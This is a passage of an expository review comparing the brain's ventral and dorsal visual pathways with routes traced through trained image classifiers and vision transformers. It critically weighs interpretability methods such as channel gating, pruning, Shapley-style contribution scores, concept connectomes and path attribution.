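# Whether neural networks develop functional pathways like the visual pathways of the brain

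## What a pathway is in the brain, and what it would be in a neural network

In monkeys and humans, visual signals leave the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, along partly separate pathways. Each pathway runs through several cortical areas, and damage to different pathways impairs different abilities. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image-recognition and language systems, also pass signals through a series of stages, and they acquire their abilities by training on examples. Some researchers have therefore asked whether training produces something like the brain's pathways inside a network, that is, computing units at different stages that work together as a connected route for one kind of input or task. The answer depends largely on what counts as a pathway.

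### The ventral and dorsal pathways

Old World monkeys have at least thirty separate visual areas, which take up about half of their cortex, according to Ungerleider and Haxby's *‘What’ and ‘where’ in the human brain* (1994). Most of these areas fall into two groups. The ventral pathway runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the lower part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. Its cells respond to features such as colour and shape, and late in the pathway a few respond specifically to faces. The dorsal pathway runs from V1 through V2, V3 and the motion area MT to the parietal lobe, near the top of the head. Its cells respond to features such as the direction and speed of movement. Along both pathways, the cells in each area respond slightly later than those in the area before, cover a larger part of the visual field and respond best to more complicated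 patterns.

The evidence that the two pathways do different jobs came mainly from lesions. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* traces it to the late nineteenth century, when experimenters found that primates with parietal damage had trouble locating objects and primates with temporal damage had trouble telling them apart. In the 1960s Schneider found a similar split in hamsters, but between the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, recount that the neuroscientist Mortimer Mishkin suspected for a time that the midbrain handled spatial vision in monkeys too. He dropped the idea when monkeys without a working superior colliculus still passed his spatial tests, which left his other candidate, the parietal cortex.

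Pohl made the critical comparison in 1973, using two tasks that Baker and Kravitz (2024) describe in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*. In the landmark task, a monkey was rewarded for choosing whichever of two covered food wells was closer to an object. In the object task, it was rewarded for choosing the right one of two different objects. Parietal lesions impaired the landmark task and temporal lesions impaired the object task, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. A single deficit is weak evidence, because any brain damage may impair the harder task. But when each lesion spares the task that the other impairs, difficulty cannot fully explain the results. MacNeil and Enns add that in a later study, larger parietal lesions caused greater deficits in judging distance, while pattern discrimination stayed intact.

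A double dissociation shows that two areas matter, but not whether either one works on signals from V1. To find out, Mishkin and his colleague Leslie Ungerleider used crossed lesions. The surgeon removes the temporal cortex on one side of the brain and V1 on the other. The monkey keeps one intact copy of each, but on opposite sides, so signals can pass between them only through the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. When the surgeon then cuts the callosum, the monkey does worse on the object task even though both remaining areas are intact, which suggests that the task depends on the connection between them. They used the same design for the spatial task, with parietal cortex in place of temporal cortex. Further lesions to different parts of V1 showed that the ventral pathway depends on central vision, whereas the dorsal pathway uses the centre and periphery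 of the visual field equally.

In 1982 Ungerleider and Mishkin combined these results with anatomical and electrical evidence into the two-pathway model, which has a ventral "what" pathway and a dorsal "where" pathway. Brain scans later supported the model in people. In experiments that Ungerleider and Haxby describe, volunteers matched either faces or the positions of small squares. Matching faces raised blood flow in the lower, temporal regions, and matching positions raised it in the upper, parietal ones. In some conditions the pictures were identical and only the instructions differed, so activity in a brain pathway can depend on the task as well as the kind of picture.

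Goodale and Milner (1992), in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action*, kept the two pathways but relabelled the dorsal one from "where" to "how". They proposed that the ventral pathway serves recognition and the dorsal pathway guides movement. Their best-known evidence comes from D.F., a patient with damage mainly to the lateral occipital cortex. She could not report the orientation of a slot, but she turned her hand correctly when asked to post a card through it. Goodale and colleagues (1994), in *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, point to patients with parietal damage who show the reverse. These patients easily describe an object's size and orientation but shape their grasp incorrectly when they reach for it.

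Ungerleider and Haxby were not persuaded. Carbon monoxide had damaged D.F.'s brain diffusely, most visibly in areas that feed both pathways, so her spared abilities might have depended on almost any part of the brain, even structures below the cortex. They also cited tests of 67 patients with parietal lesions who misjudged lengths, distances and orientations, errors that a problem with movement can't explain. Baker and Kravitz cite a later scan that partly answers the first objection by showing that D.F.'s parietal cortex responded strongly when she grasped objects. Both sides accept that there are two pathways but disagree about how to describe the dorsal pathway's function.

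### A messier picture

Anatomists have since found connections that are hard to draw as two arrows. V1 projects directly to V3, V4, MT and V6 as well as to V2. In the ventral pathway, V4 projects directly to area TE, near the end of the pathway, bypassing the area between them, TEO. Monkeys recognise objects poorly after losing TE, but not after losing only TEO. Connections also run backwards nearly everywhere. Baker and Kravitz conclude that each pathway is a recurrent network with many outlets, not an assembly line that builds one finished description of the scene.

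The pathways also exchange signals. MT, which textbooks usually place in the dorsal pathway, connects to both. In 1994 Ungerleider and Haxby cited Young's statistical analysis of cortical connections as showing "limited cross-talk" between the pathways, while Baker and Kravitz cite Young's work for the finding that MT is closer to V1, V2 and V3 than to either pathway. In humans, a large fibre bundle connects the parietal cortex to the temporal side. Grasping a cup requires information about its shape, so it would be odd if the pathways were completely isolated. Goodale himself describes them as partners, with the ventral stream selecting the object and the dorsal stream steering the hand.

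The brain may have more than two visual pathways. Pitcher and Ungerleider (2021), in *Evidence for a third visual pathway specialized for social perception*, proposed a lateral pathway for perceiving other people's faces and bodies in motion, running from early visual cortex through motion areas into the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. Pitcher (2025), in *Neuropsychological evidence of a third visual pathway specialized for social perception*, discusses a study of patients in which recognition of moving facial expressions depended on this pathway. Weiner and Gomez (2021), in *Third Visual Pathway, Anatomy, and Cognition across Species*, broadly accept the proposal but find differences between monkeys and humans, and functions beyond social perception. Other researchers would instead divide the ventral pathway in two.

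Baker and Kravitz still think the word "pathway" is worth keeping because areas within a pathway connect more densely to each other than to areas outside it. They note that nobody has settled how much denser those connections must be. The brain has no sealed-off channels, so a fair comparison should not require artificial networks to have them.

### The parts of an artificial network

The basic computing unit of a network is the node. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, give the standard description: a node takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ this gives

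a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w set how strongly each input counts, b is a constant offset, and a is the node's activation. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

Nodes sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. The number of nodes in a layer is its width, and a layer's position between input and output is its depth. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, applies each of its small filters at every position in the image. The map of activations a filter produces is called a channel, and researchers usually treat each channel as one node because all its positions share the same weights. AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that brain researchers have used widely, has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every node receives input from every node in the previous layer. The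 last layer has 1,000 nodes, one for each category of object.

Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts from random weights, compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. A second run from different random weights produces a different network with similar abilities. The order of nodes within a layer has no meaning, because swapping two nodes along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Node 17 in one run therefore has no natural counterpart in another, which makes it hard to define "the same route" in two networks.

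The neural network counterpart of a brain lesion is ablation. The experimenter switches off chosen nodes, often by setting their activations to zero, and records what the network can no longer do. Unlike surgery, ablation is exact and reversible.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models and many vision models, each block computes an update and adds it to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole network. This addition is called the residual connection. It lets a node in layer 3 influence layer 20 directly, bypassing the layers in between, much as V4 reaches TE without going through TEO. It may therefore be a mistake to look for pathways with a node in every layer.

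### Three claims under one word

A reported "pathway" in a neural network may be a chain of linked nodes, one in each layer, running from input to output. It may also be a sparse subnetwork, a small fraction of the nodes in every layer that together handle one class of image or one task. Subnetworks for different classes may share nodes. A much larger claim is that the network has split into a few parallel streams that divide most of its nodes among them, with each stream serving a whole family of tasks.

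Only the streams closely resemble the visual pathways of the brain. A cortical pathway consists of entire areas containing a great many cells. The brain has two or three of these pathways, not one per object, and each supports many abilities. A chain of single nodes would correspond to a string of individual cells, and Pohl's experiments provide no evidence about those. A subnetwork for cats is closer in size to a cortical pathway, but the brain's ventral pathway handles cats, cups and faces.

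Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others. A network could contain a thousand subnetworks, one per category, that all draw on the same nodes, and still have no streams. Baker and Kravitz complain that most deep networks are uniform feed-forward hierarchies that learn a single task, often recognition. A network trained only on recognition does only the ventral stream's job, so there is little reason to expect it to develop a dorsal stream. Scholte and colleagues predict that training a network on two unrelated tasks should separate its nodes into groups by task, most of all in the higher layers. A branch is a part of the network that the designer separates from the neighbouring parts before training, so finding one is not evidence of what training does by itself.

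### Four criteria, and a small example

A route is any set of nodes that some method picks out, with at least one in each of several successive layers. It should count as a pathway only if its nodes work together as a unit. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, set three tests for this. Their network routes signals among small modules rather than single nodes, but the tests also apply to single nodes.

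- Consistency: the same nodes, or the same pattern of use, recur. Cook and colleagues require this of separate training runs on the same tasks; one can also ask it of different images of one class.
- Self-sufficiency: the route still does its job after the removal of everything outside it.
- Distinctness: different inputs or tasks use different routes, and similar tasks share one.

None of the three criteria covers the links between layers, which the crossed-lesion experiments were designed to test, so a fourth is needed. This criterion, coherence across depth, requires that the node in use in one layer help predict the node in use in the next. If A is a node in one layer and B is the node it predicts in the next, the probability that B is in use given that A is in use must exceed the overall probability that B is in use.

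Suppose a network has four layers of four nodes each, and an experimenter shows it 100 pictures of cats and records the most active node in each layer. In every layer, one node is the most active for 80 of the pictures: A in the first layer, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. If each layer's 20 exceptions are unrelated to the exceptions in the other layers, B is the most active for 64 of the 80 pictures where A is. That is 80%, the same as B's overall rate, so knowing about A doesn't help predict B. The complete route A–B–C–D appears for only about 41 pictures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If instead the same 80 pictures produce all four nodes, the counts in each layer are unchanged, but B is the most active whenever A is, and the complete route appears for 80 pictures. The two cases are equally consistent within each layer but differ greatly in coherence.

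Even the coherent version can fail when the experimenter removes the rest of the network. Suppose D receives a weight of 0.4 from each node in the third layer, and on a typical cat picture C has an activation of 1.0 while its three neighbours have 0.5 each. The sum at D is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. The network answers "cat" only when this sum is above 0.7, so it answers correctly. If the experimenter switches off the three neighbours, the sum drops to 0.4 and the network no longer answers "cat", even though C was the most active node in its layer.

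Pictures of dogs and lorries might also produce A–B–C–D 80 times in 100. The route would then be consistent and coherent but not distinct, because it would not be specific to cats. Mixing classes can also make nodes look coherent when they are unrelated within each class. If cats favour A and B while dogs favour two other nodes, A will predict B across all the pictures because both go with cats. A coherence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images were used to calculate it.

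### The case against

An opponent can accept all of this and still deny that trained networks contain pathways. On this view, function is spread over most of the nodes. Each class draws on many nodes, each node takes part in many classes, and the less active nodes together matter as much as the most active one, as in the sum at D. A route would then be a product of the selection method, because a program that picks the most active node in every layer will return one node per layer even if the network has random weights or the picture is television static. The nodes picked for different pictures will also sometimes match by chance, more easily in a narrow layer than in a wide one.

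Cook and colleagues' work gives this position some support, since their baseline network failed most of its tasks once they blocked modules that had contributed almost nothing to the output. However, they tested one small architecture, which shouldn't be treated as typical. The opponent's view can also be tested against the pathway hypothesis. If the opponent is right, coherence should be no higher than in a null model (a calculation or a shuffled network that shows how much agreement would appear without any pathways), and a route left on its own should do no better than an equally large random selection of nodes. The random comparison is needed because large networks have a lot of spare capacity, so a large enough set of nodes may keep working even if it was never a unit.

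## Routes traced through convolutional image classifiers

A tracing method scores every node in a trained network for a particular image or class and keeps the highest-scoring nodes. The meaning of a traced route therefore depends on what the scores measure. Most of the early work, from 2018 to 2024, used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that widen from 64 channels to 512. VGG-16 is small and old by current standards, so findings about it may not apply to newer image models.

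### Critical data routing paths

In 2018 Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, placed a gate on every channel of VGG-16. A gate is a number, λ, that multiplies the channel's output. At 0 it shuts the channel off, at 1 it changes nothing, and above 1 it amplifies. For each image separately, they set all the gates to 1 and then adjusted them in 30 small steps to reduce the quantity

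L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ|λ|

Here f(x) is the network's original output for image x, and f(x; Λ) is its output with the gates Λ in place. The first term grows as the two outputs move apart. The second penalizes every open gate, with a strength γ that they set at 0.05. The network's own weights do not change. The target is the original prediction, right or wrong, so the method traces mistakes in the same way as correct answers. They kept the gates from whichever of the 30 steps had the lowest sum of the two terms while still giving the original top answer. If no step gave that answer, they counted the whole network as the route.

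They ran this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. On average, 13.51% of the nodes stayed on the route, or about 570 of the 4,224 channels. The procedure required the top answer to stay the same, so a better guide is how often the correct category was among the network's five best guesses, which fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler programs trimmed the smallest weights or the weakest channels until the top answer changed, and both stopped with almost 90% of the network still in place. Part of that gap may arise because a gate could multiply a surviving channel by up to 10, which the trimming programs could not do. The paper's supplementary material gives routes of 22.43% of the nodes for AlexNet and 12.02% for ResNet-50, a deeper network with residual connections.

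Images of one category tended to open similar gates, especially in later layers. Wang and colleagues grouped the images by their gates in a single layer, without using the labels, and the groups from deeper layers matched the true categories better. Routes also differed within a category. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three groups: fish seen from the side, anglers squatting with a fish in their hands, and a set of awkward images that included one rotated photograph. When human judges compared groupings for 100 categories, 52% of their verdicts favoured the route-based groups as more consistent and 22% favoured groups based on activations in a late layer. A category therefore seems to have several typical routes, which depend partly on how the photograph is composed.

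This evidence concerns only consistency within layers. The late layers of any accurate classifier have to separate the categories because the output depends on them, so grouping would improve with depth even if the open gates in one layer were unrelated to those in the next. Wang and colleagues adjusted all the gates together but did not measure consistency across layers.

### Silent nodes on the route

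The gates remove as much of the network as possible without changing its answer. This is called pruning, and engineers use it to make networks smaller. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) objected that a pruned network can give the original answer for a different reason.

Pruning can activate nodes that took no part in the original computation, and the pruned network may then reach its answer through them. Suppose a node replaces negative sums with zero and receives +1.0 from one neighbour and −1.5 from another. The sum is −0.5, so the node outputs zero. If pruning removes the second neighbour, the sum rises to 1.0 and the node becomes active. Khakzar and colleagues call a node "dead" for an image if its activation in the full network is zero, and they argue that dead nodes cannot carry the features that the network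 found in that image. A route that contains many dead nodes is therefore an artefact of the pruning.

To show how badly pruning can go wrong, they deliberately designed a pruning program to fail. At each step it removes the active node that matters least to the output, but it never removes a dead one. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and stopped when 10% of the nodes remained. About 69% of those nodes had originally been dead. This result shows what the pruning objective allows, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary pruning goes wrong.

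The test of Wang and colleagues' own method showed that its routes depended on the gates' starting values. When all gates started at 1, only about 8% of the nodes in the top tenth were dead. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the routes matched the nodes active in the full network much less closely. Wang and colleagues' routes were mostly sound because they had started the gates at 1, a choice they did not discuss.

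Khakzar and colleagues proposed to select nodes by their contribution to the answer. The natural measure is how much the output changes when a node goes, but that can depend on which other nodes are still there. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging the node's effect over every possible combination of the others in its layer. A layer of 512 nodes has 2⁵¹¹ such combinations, so they used two approximations:

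- NeuronMCT multiplies the node's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation, and ignores the sign. It needs a single pass through the network.
- NeuronIntGrad raises the activation from zero to its actual value in 50 steps and adds up the effect on the output.

Both give a dead node a score of exactly zero. The route then consists of the highest-scoring nodes in the whole network, regardless of layer.

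To check what these routes encode, the researchers restricted the network to one route and searched for an image that would produce the strongest response. With only 2% of the nodes left, the contribution-based routes for a photograph of figs produced images with recognisable figs. The pruned routes produced near-noise, except those found with gates that started at 1. In a photograph of a bird, the top node in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye under both contribution methods and to feathers when the gates were used. These few pictures are illustrations rather than a scored test, but they agree with the count of dead nodes.

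They also used the routes to make heat maps of the pixels that mattered to the network's answer. The maps changed when they randomized ResNet-50's weights, which partly addresses the concern that a tracing method finds the same thing in any network. When they removed the pixels the maps marked as important and retrained the network, accuracy fell about as much as it did with Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method.

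The heat maps are weaker evidence for a pathway than they may look. To calculate them, Khakzar and colleagues held every node outside the route at its original value instead of removing it. They also scored each node separately, so the ranking doesn't show whether the important nodes depend on each other.

### One route for each class

Wang and colleagues traced a route for each image, whereas Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a single route for each class. They used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each class, they scored each channel by multiplying its average activation on images of the class by the sensitivity of the class's output to that channel.

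They kept all of the early layers, reasoning that these detect colours and edges that every class needs. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the top 10% of channels, or 52 of 512. They did not retrain the network, but set the constant offsets in its output layer to zero. The reduced network then classified images only by whether they belonged to the chosen class. It accepted 98.6% of images in the class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of images outside it.

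In a test set with 1,000 images of each class, a network with these rates would accept 986 cats and 990 of the 9,000 other images, so about half of the images it accepted as cats would be something else. Even so, a tenth of the late channels kept most of the ability to recognise the class, which is some evidence of self-sufficiency. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because Yu and colleagues did not test a random tenth of the channels, or the tenth they had selected for another class.

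They describe the routes of different classes as "almost exclusive from each other". As evidence, they show that the average responses to the ten classes differ more in late channels than in early ones, and they give some examples from the cat and dog routes. They don't report how many nodes two classes share. Every route includes the early layers, so the routes can be distinct only in the second half of the network, whereas the brain's ventral and dorsal pathways separate soon after V1.

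If each class had its own route, the routes traced for two images of that class should overlap heavily. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways* by dividing the number of nodes on both routes by the number on either, then averaging over pairs of images and classes. A node here is a single position within a channel, a finer unit than Wang and colleagues used. They compared the earlier methods with their own, which trains a second network to produce the routes. This network reads the activations in all layers of the classifier and marks each node as on or off the route. Its training rewards routes that are short and preserve the classifier's answer, and the length of the route may vary from image to image.

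| How the route is selected | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet | VGG-11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates that start at 1 | 15.64% | 21.72% | 19.36% | 27.38% |
| NeuronMCT | 9.85% | 19.01% | 18.71% | 14.97% |
| NeuronIntGrad | 10.25% | 19.62% | 18.68% | 17.53% |
| Second network | 17.99% | 40.24% | 59.96% | 58.04% |
| Random selection | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

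Under the older methods, two images of the same class share between a tenth and about a quarter of their combined route. This is much less than they would share if each class had one fixed route, and it is consistent with the several groups that Wang and colleagues found among the tench images.

The much higher overlap for the second network may be a property of the tracing program as much as of the classifier. The network processes the deep layers, where the class is already clear, before it selects early nodes. Lin and colleagues intended this and describe it as injecting class information into the earlier layers. But a program that first recognised a dog and then returned a stock "dog" route would also score well on overlap. A further problem is that the classifiers in the ImageNet columns had probably memorised the pictures. To save computing time, Lin and colleagues trained them on ImageNet's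 validation images, shrunk to 32 pixels across, and tested them on the same images, where they scored over 99.9%.

The zeros in the last row are also odd. Two random selections of 10% of the nodes should have about 5% of their combined nodes in common, so the row is not a usable estimate of chance overlap.

Lin and colleagues' transfer experiment is more convincing. They took some images of a class, kept the nodes that appeared on most of those images' routes, and used this common route to classify other images of the class. On AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the common routes from the second network preserved the classifier's confidence better than those from older methods, and worked about as well when built from fewer images. A stock route could also pass this test, but only if it worked for the class.

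### Pixel diffusion pathways

In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) made the most direct claim that images of one category follow the same route. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (83% accuracy) and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (98%), then calculated how strongly a single pixel reaches each channel.

A convolutional filter combines the values in a small patch of its input into one output. To follow a pixel's value outwards, Lyu and colleagues rotated every filter by 180 degrees, so that it spread one value across a patch. They added 1 to every weight and passed the pixel through the altered filters. After each convolutional layer, a mask deleted the signal wherever the original network's activation had been zero for that image. Pooling layers, which shrink each channel by keeping the largest value in every small block, supplied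 a second mask. They measured the strength of the pixel's pathway to a channel as the total signal left in that channel.

They repeated this for every pixel. In each layer, they assigned each pixel to the channel it reached most strongly, then recorded the fraction of the image assigned to each channel. This gives 5,696 numbers per image, one for each feature map in the 13 convolutional and five pooling layers. The network has fewer distinct channels, because the 1,472 pooling maps are shrunken copies of the maps before them. The image's "main pathway" joins the channel with the largest share in each of the 18 layers.

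The claim about consistency is based on a plot of six random frog images from CIFAR-10 (category 6). According to Lyu and colleagues, the main pathways of these images coincide "at shallow layers, such as layers 3 and 8". In a second plot, of ten images from ten different categories, the pathways do not coincide in this way. They show similar plots for MNIST, including one of eight images of the digit 5.

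Lyu and colleagues do not say how many of the six images agree in each layer, in how many of the 18 layers they agree, or whether another six frog images would agree in the same places. They also do not estimate how often six unrelated images would agree by chance, which depends on the width of the layer. The comparison is also uneven because ten images are less likely than six to all share a channel, whatever their categories.

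It is unclear how many channels layer 3 has. Lyu and colleagues identify it as the first pooling layer and say that the frog images share channel 127 there, but that layer has only 64 channels. Their figures number the layers from 0, which would make layer 3 a convolutional layer with 128 channels, the last of them numbered 127. They also say that this channel corresponds to backgrounds in different orientations, so the six frog images may have shared a feature of the background at layer 3 rather than a feature of the frog.

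Lyu and colleagues do report one significance test on these categories. Across 60 images, six from each category, the profiles of 5,696 numbers differed significantly between categories (F = 2.98, against a threshold of 2.08). This supports distinctness, but any accurate classifier would probably pass the same test. The test does not concern the main pathways or their agreement at layers 3 and 8. The figures also imply that each image entered the test as a single number, and they do not explain how they reduced 5,696 numbers to one.

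One problem with the tracing procedure is that it adds 1 to the weights, turning −0.05 into 0.95 and 0.05 into 1.05. Connections that suppressed a channel now appear to support it. Trained weights are also usually small, so the differences between them are usually tiny compared with the added 1. Channels then differ mostly in their activation masks, which record where each channel was active in the original network. That would help explain the reported finding that the ten largest pathways in each layer almost cover the ten strongest feature maps.

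An optional third mask makes the problem worse by restricting the trace in each layer to the channels that are important for classification. With this mask on, large pathways necessarily cross important channels. Lyu and colleagues switched it off when they compared large pathways with strong maps, which avoids the obvious circularity in that comparison, but they do not say whether it was on for the six frogs.

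Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues is evidence against a fixed route for each category. They added faint noise to images to make the network misclassify them, which is called an adversarial attack. In 400 trials, the noise moved an image's profile further from that of a genuine image of the new category. The network therefore gave the same label to two images with very different profiles. Wang and colleagues had found that the gates of such images come to resemble those of the new category in the later layers. The two results may be compatible, since Lyu and colleagues measured distance over all 18 layers at once, and differences in the early layers could outweigh agreement in the later ones.

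### Links between concepts

The methods so far treat the channel, or one position in it, as the unit of meaning, although a channel may respond to several unrelated things and the network may represent a single thing across many channels. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, therefore traces links between concepts, each a cluster of image pieces that a layer represents similarly. It also measures how concepts in one layer affect those in later layers, which brings it closer to examining coherence across depth.

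They built a map for one class at a time. They started with the deepest layer, divided each photograph into regions according to that layer's activations, and subdivided the regions using each earlier layer in turn. Within each layer, they then clustered the regions from all the photographs and treated each cluster as a concept, such as wheels or patches of asphalt.

To link wheels in one layer to a concept in a later one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell pictures of wheels from random images. This gives a direction for "more wheel" in the earlier layer's activations. They then calculated whether a small push in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The link's weight is the fraction of the later concept's image pieces for which the push would have this effect. They repeated the calculation with different random images and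 discarded links that failed a significance test. Most of the node-tracing studies lack such a check for chance results.

VGG-16's map for tow trucks shows wheel and asphalt concepts in the eighth convolutional layer both feeding a "wheel on the road" concept in the ninth. Kowal and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. Across 50 ImageNet classes, suppressing a concept's direction reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. In the second test, image pieces shown on their own produced higher scores for the class when their concepts had stronger average links to the final answer.

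The maps look more like a dense web that narrows towards the output than like separate routes. In the three networks mapped at every layer, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. A concept had between five and 15 links through much of the network. The test of link strength averages over every path through the web, so it does not pick out any one of them.

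Each map also uses images of a single class, so it is hard to tell whether different classes follow distinct routes. The closest comparison is a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet-50 misclassified as a rickshaw. From the second of the four mapped layers on, the tricycle's collapsible hood was closer to concepts in the rickshaw map, while its wheels and handlebars matched the tricycle map. The network seems to have used parts of both maps.

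In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) returned to single channels but labelled them with concepts. For each channel, they generated a picture of the pattern it had learned, blended that picture with an input image, and measured which concepts the result evoked. They then linked concepts in channels of successive layers if the concepts rose and fell together over many images. One of their "conceptual pathways" might run from "cornered shape" to "digit 7".

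This kind of correlation cannot establish that one channel drives the next. Both measurements start from the same original image, and a picture of a 7 also contains a corner, so the measurements for the two concepts will tend to rise together even if the channels are not connected. The networks were also small, with three and five layers, and only had to tell odd digits from even ones or carnivores from herbivores.

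In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger (2025) clustered the activation patterns of whole layers rather than using individual nodes, and described each image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. When he planted a misleading colour cue in CIFAR-10, the sequences revealed it, and they collapsed when he removed the cue. A sequence shows which state each layer was in, but not which nodes produced that state.

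### Scoring whole chains

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) returns to contributions. It applies much the same measure as NeuronIntGrad to ResNet-50, with one value per channel for each of 50,000 ImageNet images. Within the channels, contributions are concentrated in fewer places than activations are. Much of a network's activity on an image therefore has little effect on the answer, so a route that follows the most active nodes may include many that hardly matter.

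A node's contribution is still a total over all the chains that pass through it. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score each chain separately, from one input pixel through one node per layer to the output. For a chain with activations a₀, a₁, …, a_L, the score is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_{L−1}) × … × (∂a₁/∂a₀) × (∂a₀/∂α) dα

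The variable α moves the input from a baseline, such as a blank image, at 0 to the real image at 1. Each factor except the last is the rate at which one activation changes with the one before it, so a single weak link makes the whole product small. The scores of all chains add up exactly to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. The formula is equivalent to one other researchers published in 2020. Liu and colleagues add a way to combine the scores of chains into scores for nodes or larger parts, and a fast search for the strongest chains. A network with 12 layers of 128 nodes has about 10²⁸ chains, and their program found the strongest on a laptop without checking them all.

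Their example from a small digit-reading network shows why the separate scores matter. One node in the first hidden layer is highly active on pictures of a 3 but has little net effect on the output for "3". The node is connected to that output by 16,384 chains. Many are strong, about as strong as those to the outputs for 8 and 9, where the node has a large net effect. But for "3", the chains that raise the output and those that lower it nearly cancel. Ranking nodes by net contribution would give this one a low score and might leave it off the route.

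## Routes traced through transformers

Liu and colleagues' chains contain one node from every layer because a signal must pass through every layer of a simple feed-forward network. In a transformer, the residual connection lets a signal skip any number of layers, so a route may not include a node from every layer. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways. One group searched image classifiers for the most influential node in every layer, even if a layer had no important one. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, replaced a language model's nodes with units that are easier to interpret and measured the connections between them.

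A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each block of the network, attention moves information between patches, and a feed-forward part passes each patch separately through a wide layer of nodes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced routes through these feed-forward nodes in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. (This is not the Wang group that put gates on VGG-16.) They say they were inspired by the visual pathway of neuroscience, by which they mean the route from the retina to the visual cortex, not the ventral and dorsal pathways beyond it. They suppose that the cells near the two ends of that route are the most sensitive but that the connections between them matter just as much.

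The study covered four networks. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward nodes per block, and ViT-L-32 has 24 blocks with 4,096. The last number in each name is the width of a patch in pixels. MAE-B-16 has almost the same structure as ViT-B-16, but it first learned to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images and only later to classify.

### Important nodes at opposite depths

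Wang and colleagues began by scoring each node on its own, with much the same measure as NeuronIntGrad:

w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w) dα

F is the probability that the network gives to the correct category, and w̄ is the node's normal activation. α raises the activation w from zero to w̄ in 20 steps. For each image, the researchers kept the five nodes with the highest scores and counted how many were in each layer.

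The important nodes in ViT-B-16 were concentrated in layers where MAE-B-16 had few, and vice versa. The two networks have the same depth, width and patch size, and both were trained on ImageNet. The depth at which important nodes appear therefore probably depends on how a network was trained, since its structure doesn't fix it. But this compares only one network of each kind, and a second ViT-B-16 with different starting weights might also differ from the first. Five nodes per image is also a very small sample of the 36,864 in a network.

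Wang and colleagues argued instead that every layer must contain at least one significant node to carry information forward, because vision networks build complex concepts out of simple patterns. They concluded that a method that finds almost no important nodes in some layers must be missing part of the route. This argument is weak for a transformer, because the residual connection can carry information past a layer whose nodes add little.

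### A search for one node per layer

To find a complete path, Wang and colleagues required a node in every layer and scored the chosen nodes together. The search starts at the input:

1. In the first layer, it scores every node alone and keeps the best one.
2. In the second layer, it scores every node in combination with the one already kept, and again keeps the best.
3. It continues in this way to the last layer and never changes an earlier choice.

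A network with 12 layers of 3,072 nodes has about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths. The search computes only 36,864 scores per image, but it can miss the best path because it fixes the first node before trying later ones.

The joint score extends a standard technique called integrated gradients. In the usual version, all the chosen nodes rise together from zero to their normal activations, and each node's activation is paired with the output's sensitivity to that same node:

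Σₙ w̄ₙ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂wₙ) dα

The total equals the change in the output when the whole set goes from zero to normal. Wang and colleagues print a different formula, both in the conference proceedings and in the public preprint:

JAS = Σₙ w̄ₙ ∫₀¹ Σₗ (∂F/∂wₗ) dα

JAS stands for joint attribution score. The inner sum covers every chosen node regardless of n, so the formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the sensitivities.

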